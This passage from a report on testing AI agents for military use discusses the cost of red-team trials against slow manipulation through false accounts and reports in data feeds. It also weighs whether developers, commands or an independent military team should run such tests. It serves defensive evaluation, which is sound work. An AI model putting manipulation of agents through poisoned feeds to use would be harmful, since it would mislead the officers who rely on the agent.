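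Slow attacks are also hard to imitate. SABER's experiments last at least seven days each, but a patient bot operator can build an account's reputation over months. A red team could give its false accounts an invented history in the copy, but it would have to guess what a careful adversary would write.

The main expense is staff time. If three officers each spend half an hour on each of the 400 trials, the exercise takes 600 working hours, or five weeks of full-time work for each officer. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 trials without a failure, or about nine months at the same pace, so nobody is likely to do it with a human staff. Running the agent also costs money. Sok told companies that the Army would have a problem with a pilot that looked great but ended with inflated charges for tokens.

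### Who should run the tests

*AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) attributes that view to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The view is reasonable for anything that happens during training, because only the developer can examine the training data. Ginsberg's test for absorbed influence is also partly the developer's responsibility. But a company can't test how an officer at a particular command reacts to a false report in a feed the company has never seen, and it has a commercial interest in a good result.

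The command that uses the agent knows its feeds and has the staff to run the exercise, but it would be assessing itself. An independent military team, similar to the one DeHenre proposed, could run it instead, with the command's officers as participants. According to Bastian's slides, no organisation in the Pentagon had proper guidelines in March 2025 to certify, accredit and employ AI red teams. The department had set phases for testing a system's cyber security, but no equivalent for attacks on AI. The Pentagon's operational test office is one of SABER's partners and would be a natural choice to take responsibility for such rules.

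Testers will have to repeat the test because a new model, memory system or data feed can change any of the shares in the worked example. A large command could probably afford to run a short set of automated trials after every update and the full exercise once or twice a year.
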